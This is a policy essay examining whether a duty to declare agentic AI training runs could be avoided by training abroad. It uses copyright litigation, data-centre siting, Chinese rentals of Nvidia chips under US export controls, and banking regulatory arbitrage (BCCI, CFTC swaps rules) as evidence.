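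In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) warns that countries with restrictive rules will lose the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. He supports the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise, though he thinks an unrestricted exception would produce larger economic gains. His warning is a prediction, and examples of developers that had left would strengthen it.

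It is hard to find a clear example of a company training a model abroad to avoid copyright law. Stability was based in London and its model was trained in the United States, but it may have used American data centres simply because they were an ordinary place to rent a large number of chips. The court had no reason to decide why Stability used them, and the outcome would have been the same if the company had never thought about copyright.

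The behaviour of American developers is also hard to interpret. Copyright owners have sued them many times, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated copies of books. Yet leading American companies have not moved their main training operations to Japan. They may care more about the supply of chips and electricity than about copyright law, or they may expect to win at home, because American law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. If developers find American law lenient enough, their decision to stay is weak evidence of what they would do under a strict law.

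A European developer, by contrast, can rent computers in the United States and get both a large supply of chips and the fair use defence. An outsider will then struggle to tell whether the law influenced the choice. The copyright evidence therefore shows that developers can gain a legal benefit from training abroad, but not how often they go abroad for that reason.

### What this means for a declaration duty

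In *Getty*, Stability was based in the UK and supplied its model there, but Getty had no training claim to pursue once it was clear that the training had happened elsewhere. If a declaration duty applied only to training on a country's own territory, a developer that ran its agentic stage abroad would have the same defence.

A condition on supply can cover training done abroad, but it needs careful wording. Getty's import claim failed because the 1988 Act covered only infringing copies, and Recital 106 is open to dispute because Article 53 refers to copyright law, which is territorial. A declaration duty could avoid both problems by expressly covering training anywhere in the world. It would also apply whether or not the weights contained anything unlawful, because the developer would only have to describe how it made them.

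The cases also suggest that the developer should have to supply the facts. Getty spent millions of pounds on its case and still could not show that any training took place in the UK. It later complained about "the lack of transparency requirements" and urged governments to introduce stronger ones, BusinessCloud reports. Getty probably found no evidence of British training because there had been none. But a regulator would be in a similarly weak position if it had to prove where and how a training run took place before it could ask about it. If disclosure is a condition of sale, the developer has to provide the information or stay out of the market.

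Most copying of protected works takes place when a developer collects data and pretrains the base model. In an agentic stage, the model learns largely from its own attempts at tasks, although the tasks may contain protected code or documents. A developer that wanted to avoid copyright law would therefore move data collection and pretraining first, and might leave the agentic stage at home. The copyright cases show how the law treats training abroad in general, but they offer little evidence about which stage a developer would choose to move.

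Training abroad also does not free a developer from copyright law altogether, because almost every country has some. Getty could continue its dispute with Stability in the American courts, where it had also sued. But if a host country has no declaration duty, nobody there is entitled to a declaration. In this respect, moving an agentic stage abroad could be more effective at avoiding legal duties than moving the copying.

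On the other hand, developers probably have less reason to move training to avoid a declaration than to avoid copyright rules. Strict copyright rules can force a developer to negotiate licences with many owners, remove material from its training data or risk large damages. A declaration takes some staff time and may expose trade secrets, but the developer can still train the model as planned. If developers rarely move training to escape copyright, they seem less likely to move it to avoid describing it, unless they fear that a regulator will stop the run because of the description or that the description will leak to a competitor.

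Enforcement would also work differently. Copyright owners look for infringements because they can win compensation, and they sometimes find clues in a model's output, as Getty did with its watermarks. No owner would have a claim over an undeclared agentic training stage, so a regulator would have to do the checking. Users may notice that a model is good at operating software, but they can't tell from this which tasks and rewards the developer used, or whether it declared them to an authority.

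## Why data centres are built abroad, and whether law moves them

The argument's fourth premise is that avoiding a declaration duty is worth more to a developer than the cost of moving. No country has such a duty yet, so we can't observe developers leaving because of one. But where companies choose to build data centres gives some idea of how much the law matters to them. There is also one clear case of developers moving AI work for legal reasons. Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad because US law restricts what they can buy for use at home.

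### Where the computers are

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining tenth, according to 2025 Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). These shares are approximate, because Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered only 10–20% of global capacity. They are based on where the machines are, regardless of who owns or rents them.

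Smaller amounts of computing power are spread much more widely. Gomes also cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that counted "cloud regions", the places where the big cloud companies rent out computers to the public. It found them in 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Some countries had only chips suited to inference (running a finished model), not the more powerful ones used for training. A developer that needs a few hundred chips therefore has dozens of countries to choose from, far more than one that needs tens of thousands.

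### Sites abroad that could hold the stage

The agentic stage in the earlier rough calculation needed about 51,000 chips for two months. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as the chips assumed there, so 23,000 of them would be enough. A Norwegian project announced in 2025 planned to run 100,000 Nvidia chips on 230 megawatts. At the same power per chip, 23,000 chips would need about 53 megawatts.

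Companies have announced several foreign sites that are much bigger than this. The table gives the sizes and dates in their announcements.

| Site | Announced size | Announced timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi (G42, OpenAI and others) | 1 gigawatt, on a campus planned for 5 | First 200 megawatts in 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia (several sites) | 1.9 gigawatts | By 2030 |
| Narvik, Norway (Nscale and Aker) | 230 megawatts, with room for 290 more | 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 |
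| Visakhapatnam, India (Google) | About 1 gigawatt | In stages, 2026 to 2030 |
| Kulai, Malaysia (YTL) | Up to 500 megawatts | In stages since 2024 |
| Fouju, France (MGX, Mistral and others) | 1.4 gigawatts | From 2028 |

On paper, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could run the stage nearly four times over, but companies often announce capacity years before they have it. Nscale, a London company that rents out AI chips, told investors it had contracts worth about $103 billion, according to 智东西's *被黄仁勋看中，曾辍学挖矿的他，拿下3000亿AI算力大单，把公司估值做到2300亿* (2026). The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* objects that many of those contracts depend on buildings that do not exist yet. Even when a site is finished, a developer can't use it if another customer has already reserved it for several years.

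### Training sites and serving sites

Many foreign data centres are meant mainly to serve users. When OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi project, it emphasised that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Customers notice delays, so companies want computers reasonably close to them, and some governments and businesses insist that their data stay in the country. Neither consideration applies to training, which can take place wherever there are enough chips and power.

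This distinction matters less for moving an agentic stage than for moving pretraining, because most of an agentic stage's computing goes to generating rollouts, which is much the same work as answering customers. A data centre built to serve users could generate rollouts at night, when demand is low, and send them to a trainer elsewhere. But it may lack the fast links that the trainer needs.

### Why companies choose a site

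Electricity is usually the first constraint. Nscale has secured hydroelectric power in Norway and cheap power in Portugal, and it plans a private grid of more than 8 gigawatts in West Virginia. 智东西 attributes the company's low costs largely to these deals. Nscale seems to have chosen these places for their power rather than for lax AI law, since two of the three are in Europe.

Land and planning rules matter too, and they show that law can move data centres. In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new ones because they were using so much land and electricity. Many companies instead built in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Singapore began approving a limited number again in 2022, but Johor had already become one of the main data-centre hubs in South-East Asia. The Singaporean rule prevented any new construction, though, so companies had no way to comply and still build there.

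Governments also use tax breaks to attract data centres. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. American states have long offered tax breaks too, although these have become less popular.

Data centres have become unpopular in much of the United States. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that anger over data centres and electricity prices helped a wave of Democrats win in the November midterm elections. Technology companies have responded by promising to accept smaller subsidies, keep fewer secrets and pay more to host communities. The size of some projects helps explain the anger. One proposed in Box Elder County, Utah, would cover about 40,000 acres and might use nine gigawatts. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want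 Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that companies may turn to Latin America, though they could also look for a more welcoming county in the United States.

Many governments want AI computers on their own soil so that they depend less on foreign ones. The European Union plans to co-finance several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The case for such projects grew stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off access to AI models after a US national security order. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, writes that Washington switched off a model in three days, and calls this an investment risk for Canadian provinces that hope to host data centres. A local data centre gives a country limited independence if its chips and models are American.

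### Whether AI rules have made anyone leave

AI companies have often said regulation might drive them away. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, but California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco.

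In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (those that could handle images as well as text) in the EU, because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. It did not move any training, and doing so would not have helped, because the rules in question applied to what Meta did in Europe.

No leading developer is publicly known to have moved a training run to another country to avoid an AI safety law. This is only weak evidence that law doesn't affect where developers train, because today's laws give them almost nothing to gain by moving. California's developers already train many of their models in other states, such as Texas, where power and land are easier to get, and California's SB 53 still applies to them. If a country imposed strict requirements only on training within its borders, developers might train elsewhere.

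### What avoiding a declaration is worth

A developer that rented 23,000 chips for two months at $3 per chip per hour would use about 33 million chip-hours and pay about $100 million. A data centre abroad that charged 10% less would save it $10 million. Writing the declaration might occupy a few specialists for a month, at a cost of perhaps $200,000. Ordinary differences in price are therefore far larger than the cost of the paperwork, and moving abroad only to avoid the paperwork would make little business sense.

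The duty becomes much more expensive if the developer has to wait for permission. Leaving those 23,000 chips idle for a week would cost more than $11 million in rent, and a competitor might release its product first. Fear of a leak or a ban would add to the burden. So Premise 4 is much more plausible for a duty that involves approval or detailed disclosure than for a simple notice.

A developer that already rents a suitable cluster abroad, and has copied its weights there to serve customers, would pay very little extra to run its next agentic stage there, so it might do so for a modest legal advantage. The premise is most likely to hold for the largest developers, because they have computers in several countries and can choose where to run each job.

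### Chinese developers and rented American chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening the restrictions several times and sometimes loosening them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips, and introduced case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, remained off limits.

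The controls also cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign subsidiary of a company headquartered in China (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But these rules applied to the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could still use chips over the internet if a British company owned them and kept them in Norway. As late as 6 November 2026, American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

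Several Chinese companies took advantage of this. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rented 2,304 B200 chips from Nscale in Norway and accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation (described in Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*). The chips are in Glomfjord, a village in northern Norway (Seglsten, 2026, *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*). Using Nscale's stock market filing, Morales (2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*) identifies the tenant as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. Nscale has since agreed deals worth about $3 billion with Chinese companies, including one in which Tencent would use about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, although the deals are at different stages (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements*).

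Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 was the starting point for Cursor's Composer 2, has looked for data centre capacity in both Asia and Europe. In November 2026 it was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, though it also asked about training capacity (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC).

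| Developer | Place | Reported size | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200 chips | Nscale needs a US licence to continue |
| Tencent | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 chips | Planned, subject to the new US rule |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | $150 million of Blackwell capacity | Abandoned in November |
| Moonshot | Europe | 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference | Talks reported in November |

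It is not always clear how much of this was training. ByteDance, for example, could use the Norwegian chips to train a model, run a chatbot or recommend videos. There is better evidence of training in other cases. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The US government says that Moonshot rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

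None of these clusters could finish the agentic stage in the rough calculation within two months. It would take about 20 months on ByteDance's 2,304 chips in Norway and nearly six months on 8,000 B200s. Smaller stages would fit easily, and a company could rent from several providers.

This is the best available example of jurisdictional arbitrage in AI training, with some qualifications. Renting chips is different from smuggling them, which is evasion. Gomes mentions that US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The rentals generally appeared lawful at the time, but the US government now disputes the legality of some past arrangements, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considers the government's position contestable. The Chinese companies were also avoiding a rule made by the country where the chips were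 designed, whereas the developer in the running example avoids a rule made by its home country or its customers' countries.

The biggest difference is what the companies stood to gain. Without rented capacity, a Chinese developer could not use the best chips at all, so it had reason to put up with foreign providers, long-distance connections and political risk. Under a declaration duty, a developer would keep its chips but have to describe what it did with them. Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes activity towards offshore providers that regulators find harder to observe. The rentals fit that pattern and show that developers will move when a law denies them something essential, but they don't show whether developers would move to avoid a disclosure.

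### The US rule of November 2026

The gap closed, at least in law, on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a customer headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of these countries. It doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media.

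The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre later starts to provide a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator will need a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or face future export restrictions. The Bureau will review applications case by case.

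"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 36,000 units, so the threshold is about 333 of these chips. If data centres are linked to work as a unit, their capacity is added together. ByteDance's cluster in Norway was nearly seven times the threshold.

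A threshold of 333 chips is low for a frontier developer, which would need more than 11 years to finish the stage with that many, according to the rough calculation. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 older chips with a score of about 15,800 each, or 8 million in total. A Chinese company could still rent that much computing power abroad without triggering the requirement, and use it to train a moderately capable agent.

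The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. Exporters don't need a licence if the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States or owned by one, but they have to file reports. The Bureau also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips. A government hoping to attract developers with lenient rules would have to consider this threat, although it concerns only export controls, not AI safety.

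The announcement led Moonshot that same week to drop a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nscale will need a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, and may not get one (Faisal, 2026, *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*).

Congress may go further. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would add control over remote access to the export control statute. Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A statute would be harder for a later administration to undo than a rule, which the Commerce Department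 can amend. The Department is accepting comments on this rule until 19 January 2027.

The United States took four years after its first chip controls to make a rule on renting, although the gap was well known. Once it acted, it changed behaviour in Indonesia within days without sending anyone there, because data centres need its permission to keep using and buying the chips. Few other countries have comparable leverage, and a European government that imposed a declaration duty could not threaten an Indonesian data centre in this way.

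### Pressure on American developers to stay at home

American developers are free to use Nvidia chips abroad in most places, but the US government often attaches conditions. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. That many chips is enough for the stage in the rough calculation. A developer that chose the Gulf to escape an American legal duty would therefore move its training to a site whose operator already reports to the US government. Those reports cover security and who uses the chips, rather than what a model learns.

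The November 2026 rule removed another possible obstacle. It formally repealed the January 2025 licence requirement for unpublished model weights, so a US developer can send its base model to most foreign data centres without a licence.

Foreign sites also carry security risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries seeking to harm a rival may become increasingly interested in data centres. An attack during a training run could destroy months of work and expensive equipment, and the developer's own government would find it harder to protect a site abroad. This matters less for a short stage, since the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and resume the run at another site.

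On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened American companies that build data centres abroad with "a tremendous tax". He first said he would not allow them to build abroad, then said they could if they paid, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He said China would otherwise take all the data centres, and that his administration would block a proposed one in Finland. He also said he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

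It is unclear what will come of Trump's threat to tax companies that build data centres abroad. He did not explain how the tax would work, and Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that he named no legal authority for it. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centres in other countries, so a broad tax would affect some of the largest US companies. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) places the threat in the context of the midterm elections, in which voters had just shown considerable hostility to data centres in the US.

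The threat is also hard to reconcile with the rule that the Commerce Department published the day before, which favours American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia and the other three restricted countries. A tax on building abroad might not affect a developer that only rents there. A company planning a ten-year investment still has to take the threat seriously, but a developer looking for somewhere to run one agentic stage would probably care more about rental prices.

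### How many hosts are left

A developer that wants to avoid a declaration duty needs a country with enough chips, US permission to use them, a stable power supply and no equivalent duty.

An American developer could plausibly use data centres in about ten countries over the next few years: Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Britain, Canada, Japan, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia is slightly less plausible. Probably no more than half of the ten could offer 23,000 advanced chips at a few months' notice, and the largest developers would have the best chance of getting them because they already own or lease capacity there. Using a site in the EU doesn't in itself bring a model under the AI Act. Finland is less certain after Trump's remarks, and sites in the Gulf depend on American licences.

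A Chinese developer has almost no dependable foreign host for a run of this size. It would need American permission to use more than about 333 B200s at a site in any foreign country. It could use Chinese chips abroad, but China produces far fewer advanced chips than Nvidia sells, and its developers need them at home. Licences could reopen some existing sites in Norway, Iceland and Indonesia to Chinese developers. Without licences, the realistic options are to train in China or use small clusters elsewhere.

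A European developer has the widest choice, because it can use the United States, which has no federal duty to declare training. It could avoid New York's law by renting chips in Texas and doing nothing in New York. It could also use most of the countries open to an American company. In Malaysia, however, the new licence requirement applies to chips bound for European companies, so renting from an American-owned data centre would be simplest. The June shutdown is a reason to be cautious about relying on American suppliers, but the same caution applies to nearly every large cluster outside China, including those in Europe.

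## What happened in finance when rules differed between countries

AI developers have so far had little to gain from moving training to avoid a safety law, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do under a stricter one. Banks have faced different rules in different countries for decades, and economists have measured how they responded. The results are evidence about whether avoiding a rule is worth the cost of moving (premise 4). Regulators also rewrote their rules several times to cover business that banks had placed abroad, which is evidence about how far a home country's law can reach (premise 3).

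### Bank lending and lighter rules

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending by banks from 26 mostly rich countries to borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries they calculated how fast the lending grew in a year:

Flow = 100 × (ln Cₜ − ln Cₜ₋₁)

Here Cₜ is the total that residents of the borrowing country owed to the lending country's banks at the end of year t. Three worldwide surveys of bank regulators supplied measures of how strict each country's rules were. The economists then estimated a and b in this equation:

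Flow = a × (strictness in the banks' home country) + b × (strictness in the borrowers' country) + other factors

The other factors included distance, language, income and the legal protection of creditors. If banks shift business to avoid rules, a should be positive and b negative. The study found this for most kinds of rule.

The effects were moderate. Lending grew 2.9% a year on average. It grew about 2.25 percentage points faster in the country that restricted banks' activities least than in the country that restricted them most, other things being equal. Loans of $10 billion would grow to about $13 billion after ten years at the average rate, and to about $17 billion at a rate 2.25 points higher. Capital rules, which set how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses, had a smaller effect. When a home country's capital rules were stricter by one standard deviation (a typical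 difference between countries), its banks' foreign lending grew about one percentage point faster.

The study also looked at disclosure, its closest measure to a declaration duty. A one-standard-deviation increase in the transparency of banks' financial statements was associated with 1.6 points more growth in lending out of a country and 0.9 points less growth in lending into it. But some versions of this estimate were weak or statistically insignificant. A published financial statement also reveals more to competitors than a confidential notice to a regulator does.

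It is harder to show that the rules caused the flows, because a government might tighten its rules when a lot of foreign money is arriving, or relax them when too little is. Houston and colleagues tried several ways around this problem. They compared changes in rules with changes in flows, which removes permanent differences between countries. They also predicted each country's rules from facts that supposedly do not matter to foreign lenders, such as its latitude, its ethnic diversity and how long it had been independent. The results held up, but latitude and a long history of independence tend to go with wealth and stable institutions, which lenders care about a great deal, and the study could only partly control for these.

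Laxer rules attracted much more lending when the borrowing country was also rich and protected property and creditors well. This fits the earlier conclusion that Japan or Norway is a more plausible host for AI training than a small tax haven, because a developer sending valuable weights abroad would also want reliable courts there.

### Subsidiaries, branches and returning risk

When a bank lends abroad directly or through a foreign branch, its home country's rules generally still apply. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company and mainly follows the rules of the country where it is incorporated. Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2020), in *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, used this difference to test for arbitrage among American banking groups from 1995 to 2013.

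The average probability that an American banking group had a subsidiary in a given foreign country was 7%. It was 1.2 percentage points higher, or about a sixth, where the country's regulation was one standard deviation weaker. For branches, the relation was weak and depended entirely on including Britain. A bank that only wanted to be near its customers should have had similar reasons to open a branch or a subsidiary, so the difference makes the legal explanation more convincing.

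Banking groups with subsidiaries in weakly regulated countries were riskier as a whole and contributed more to the risk of a wider crisis in the United States. When the host countries' rules were weaker by one standard deviation, a common measure of a group's potential losses was 11.8% higher and its contribution to systemic risk was 9.8% higher. Location may not have caused all of the difference, because reckless banks may prefer lenient countries. Frame and colleagues found the link between weak rules and risk mainly among groups with poor internal risk controls. Groups with good controls were more likely to place subsidiaries in lenient countries, but they had fewer problems there.

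The rules in a bank's home country may also change which customers it accepts abroad. *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2011) examined lending to 9,617 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where foreign banks controlled about 80% of the industry's assets by 2008. The study compared towns within the same country. For example, it could compare a Czech town served mostly by an Austrian-owned bank with one served mostly by a Belgian-owned bank. Both towns had the same Czech rules, so any difference might reflect the rules in Austria and Belgium.

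The economists treated lending to firms without externally audited accounts as a sign of risk-taking. These firms were 6.9% less likely to be refused credit in towns whose banks faced tight restrictions on their activities at home than in towns whose banks faced loose ones. There was no such difference for audited firms. This suggests that banks looked abroad for risks they could not take at home. However, the survey did not record which bank had refused a firm, so the economists had to infer it from the branches in each town. Banks may also have chosen where to open branches based on the kind of borrowers in each town.

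### BCCI and the missing supervisor

The regulators of the banks in these studies knew who the banks were and roughly what they did. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded in 1972, organized itself so that no regulator was responsible for the whole bank.

BCCI had a holding company and one main bank in Luxembourg, another main bank in the Cayman Islands, and its operational headquarters in London. A minister told the British Parliament that the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman bank had 63 in 28 countries (Hansard, 1992). Other subsidiaries and affiliates ran another 255 offices.

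*The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on the affair, explains why each authority left BCCI to somebody else:

- **Luxembourg** did not supervise the group as a whole because BCCI did no banking business there.
- **The Cayman Islands** did not regulate the banks they licensed, which was why banks went there.
- **The Bank of England** regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore as the responsibility of the other two.

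BCCI also used different auditors for its Luxembourg and Cayman halves, so for years no accountant saw all of the books either. The case shows how a company can start with lawful arbitrage and then use it as cover for evasion. Splitting a bank between countries was legal, but BCCI used the split to hide fraud, including its secret ownership of American banks.

John Heimann, then New York's chief bank regulator, did stop BCCI from buying a bank in the 1970s. The applicant was a young man with little money of his own, and Heimann found that BCCI was behind him. He learned that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts. He concluded that nobody could determine its true financial condition, and he was able to block the application on that basis without proving that BCCI had done anything wrong.

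Other authorities were slower, even when they had evidence. In early 1990 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, by then BCCI's sole auditor, told the Bank of England about heavy losses and signs of fraud. The Bank tried to keep BCCI alive with money from Abu Dhabi, whose government and royal family owned most of BCCI. It let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators later could not reach them. It also withheld information that the US Federal Reserve had requested about BCCI's lending, which delayed the Federal Reserve's investigation by about eight months. The Bank provisionally agreed to let BCCI reorganise as three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, although the lack of a single supervisor had caused the problem.

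The Bank of England changed its mind in June 1991, after a damning report from Price Waterhouse, when a Manhattan prosecutor was close to charging BCCI. Regulators closed BCCI on 5 July. About a million small depositors lost their deposits, according to *BCCI's Relationship with Foreign Governments, Central Banks, and International Organizations*, another chapter of the Senate report. For premise 5, detection was only part of the difficulty, because the British authorities found out more than a year before the closure but had their own reasons for keeping quiet.

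### Consolidated supervision

Consolidated supervision means that one lead authority oversees a whole corporate group, including its foreign branches and subsidiaries. Regulators had accepted the idea before BCCI collapsed. The Basle Committee (now spelled Basel), an informal group of bank supervisors from twelve countries, including Luxembourg, had published principles for dividing supervisory responsibility in 1975 and revised them in 1983. But GAO's *International Banking* (1994), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, concluded from the BCCI case that members had not fully put the principles into practice.

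The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned the principles into four firmer expectations:

1. A capable home authority should supervise every international bank on a consolidated basis. It should receive and check information about the bank's worldwide business, and it should be able to forbid corporate structures that obstruct supervision.
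2. Before a bank opens an office abroad, both the home and the host authority should consent.
3. The home authority should have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host authority finds that any of these conditions is not met, it can restrict the bank or refuse to let it in.

The fourth standard gives a home country a reason to supervise properly, because its banks may otherwise be unable to expand. It also generalizes Heimann's reasoning by letting a host country turn a bank away if no competent authority supervises the whole bank, even without evidence of misconduct. A host that still wants to admit the bank may do so if it supervises the local offices itself.

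The United States had already enacted a stricter version in the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. Under the Act, the Federal Reserve can approve a foreign bank's new branch only if it finds that the home authority supervises the bank comprehensively and on a consolidated basis. A bank structured like BCCI would have had great difficulty meeting that test.

The international standards were voluntary and drew criticism. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that they did not significantly improve regulation and contained gaps that banks could exploit. GAO pointed out that the standards were rather general, and that supervisors knew too little about how their foreign counterparts worked to judge which were capable. It recommended a clearinghouse for such information and reviews by teams of foreign experts. The Basle Committee (1996) later published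 29 recommendations for dealing with problems that supervisors had met in applying the standards. It prepared them with a group of supervisors from offshore banking centres, which banks had used to avoid oversight.

### How American banks moved their swaps

BCCI operated outside the law. The next case involves some of the world's best-known banks, which had large legal departments and were already under consolidated supervision.

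A swap is a contract to exchange payments. One party might pay a fixed rate of interest on a notional sum while the other pays a rate that moves with the market. In 2008 the American insurer AIG almost collapsed, largely because of credit swaps that one of its units had sold, many of them through a London office, and the US government rescued the parent company. Two years later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required swap dealers to register and report their trades. It also required many common swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and collect deposits (called margin) against losses.

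Under the Act, these rules cover activity abroad that has a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, had to decide how this applied to American banks' foreign subsidiaries. Its 2013 guidance relied heavily on whether the American parent guaranteed the subsidiary's swaps. This was reasonable, because if the parent had promised to pay, any losses would end up in the United States.

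Suppose the London subsidiary of a New York bank agrees to a swap with a German insurer. The bank guarantees that it will pay if the subsidiary cannot, so the American rules apply. The bank then drops the guarantee from future contracts. The same traders can still offer the insurer the same swap, but most of the American rules no longer cover it.

*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) reported that hundreds of billions of dollars of trades had seemingly vanished from the American data. The banks, which included Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, had changed a few key words in some contracts and shifted other trades to affiliates in London, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks moved billions in trades beyond CFTC's reach*. *Vanishing Act* (Levinson, 2015), an extract from the same investigation, reported that by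 December 2014 some American swaps markets had lost 95% of their trading volume in less than two years.

The 95% figure applies only to certain swap markets, and guarantees were not the only cause. European dealers also had reasons to avoid American counterparties, whose involvement could bring a trade under the new rules. Still, the banks responded quickly to the rule, which they could avoid by editing a document.

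The risk may have stayed in the United States. People in the markets told Levinson that the American banks would still be responsible for the losses. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial rules, and its *Financial Reform Newsletter* (2015) accused the banks of pretending that the parents no longer backed their affiliates. A parent with no legal duty to rescue a subsidiary may do so anyway, because clients would stop trusting the whole group if it let one part fail.

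### The regulator's changing definitions

The CFTC tried several times to describe which subsidiaries its rules should cover.

| Date | Main test for an American bank's foreign subsidiary | What stayed outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 guidance | The parent guarantees its swaps, or it acts as a "conduit" that passes swap risk to American affiliates | Other subsidiaries' swaps with non-American clients |
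| October 2016 proposal, never adopted | The parent includes it in its consolidated accounts | Little, for a large bank |
| 2020 rule | The client has explicit recourse to an American company, or the subsidiary is a "significant risk subsidiary" | Unguaranteed subsidiaries of groups that the Federal Reserve supervises |

The CFTC's 2016 proposal would have been the hardest to avoid, because a bank can delete a guarantee at almost no cost but cannot easily drop a large subsidiary from its accounts while still owning it. The CFTC never finalized the proposal, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Finalizes Rule for Cross-Border Swaps*.

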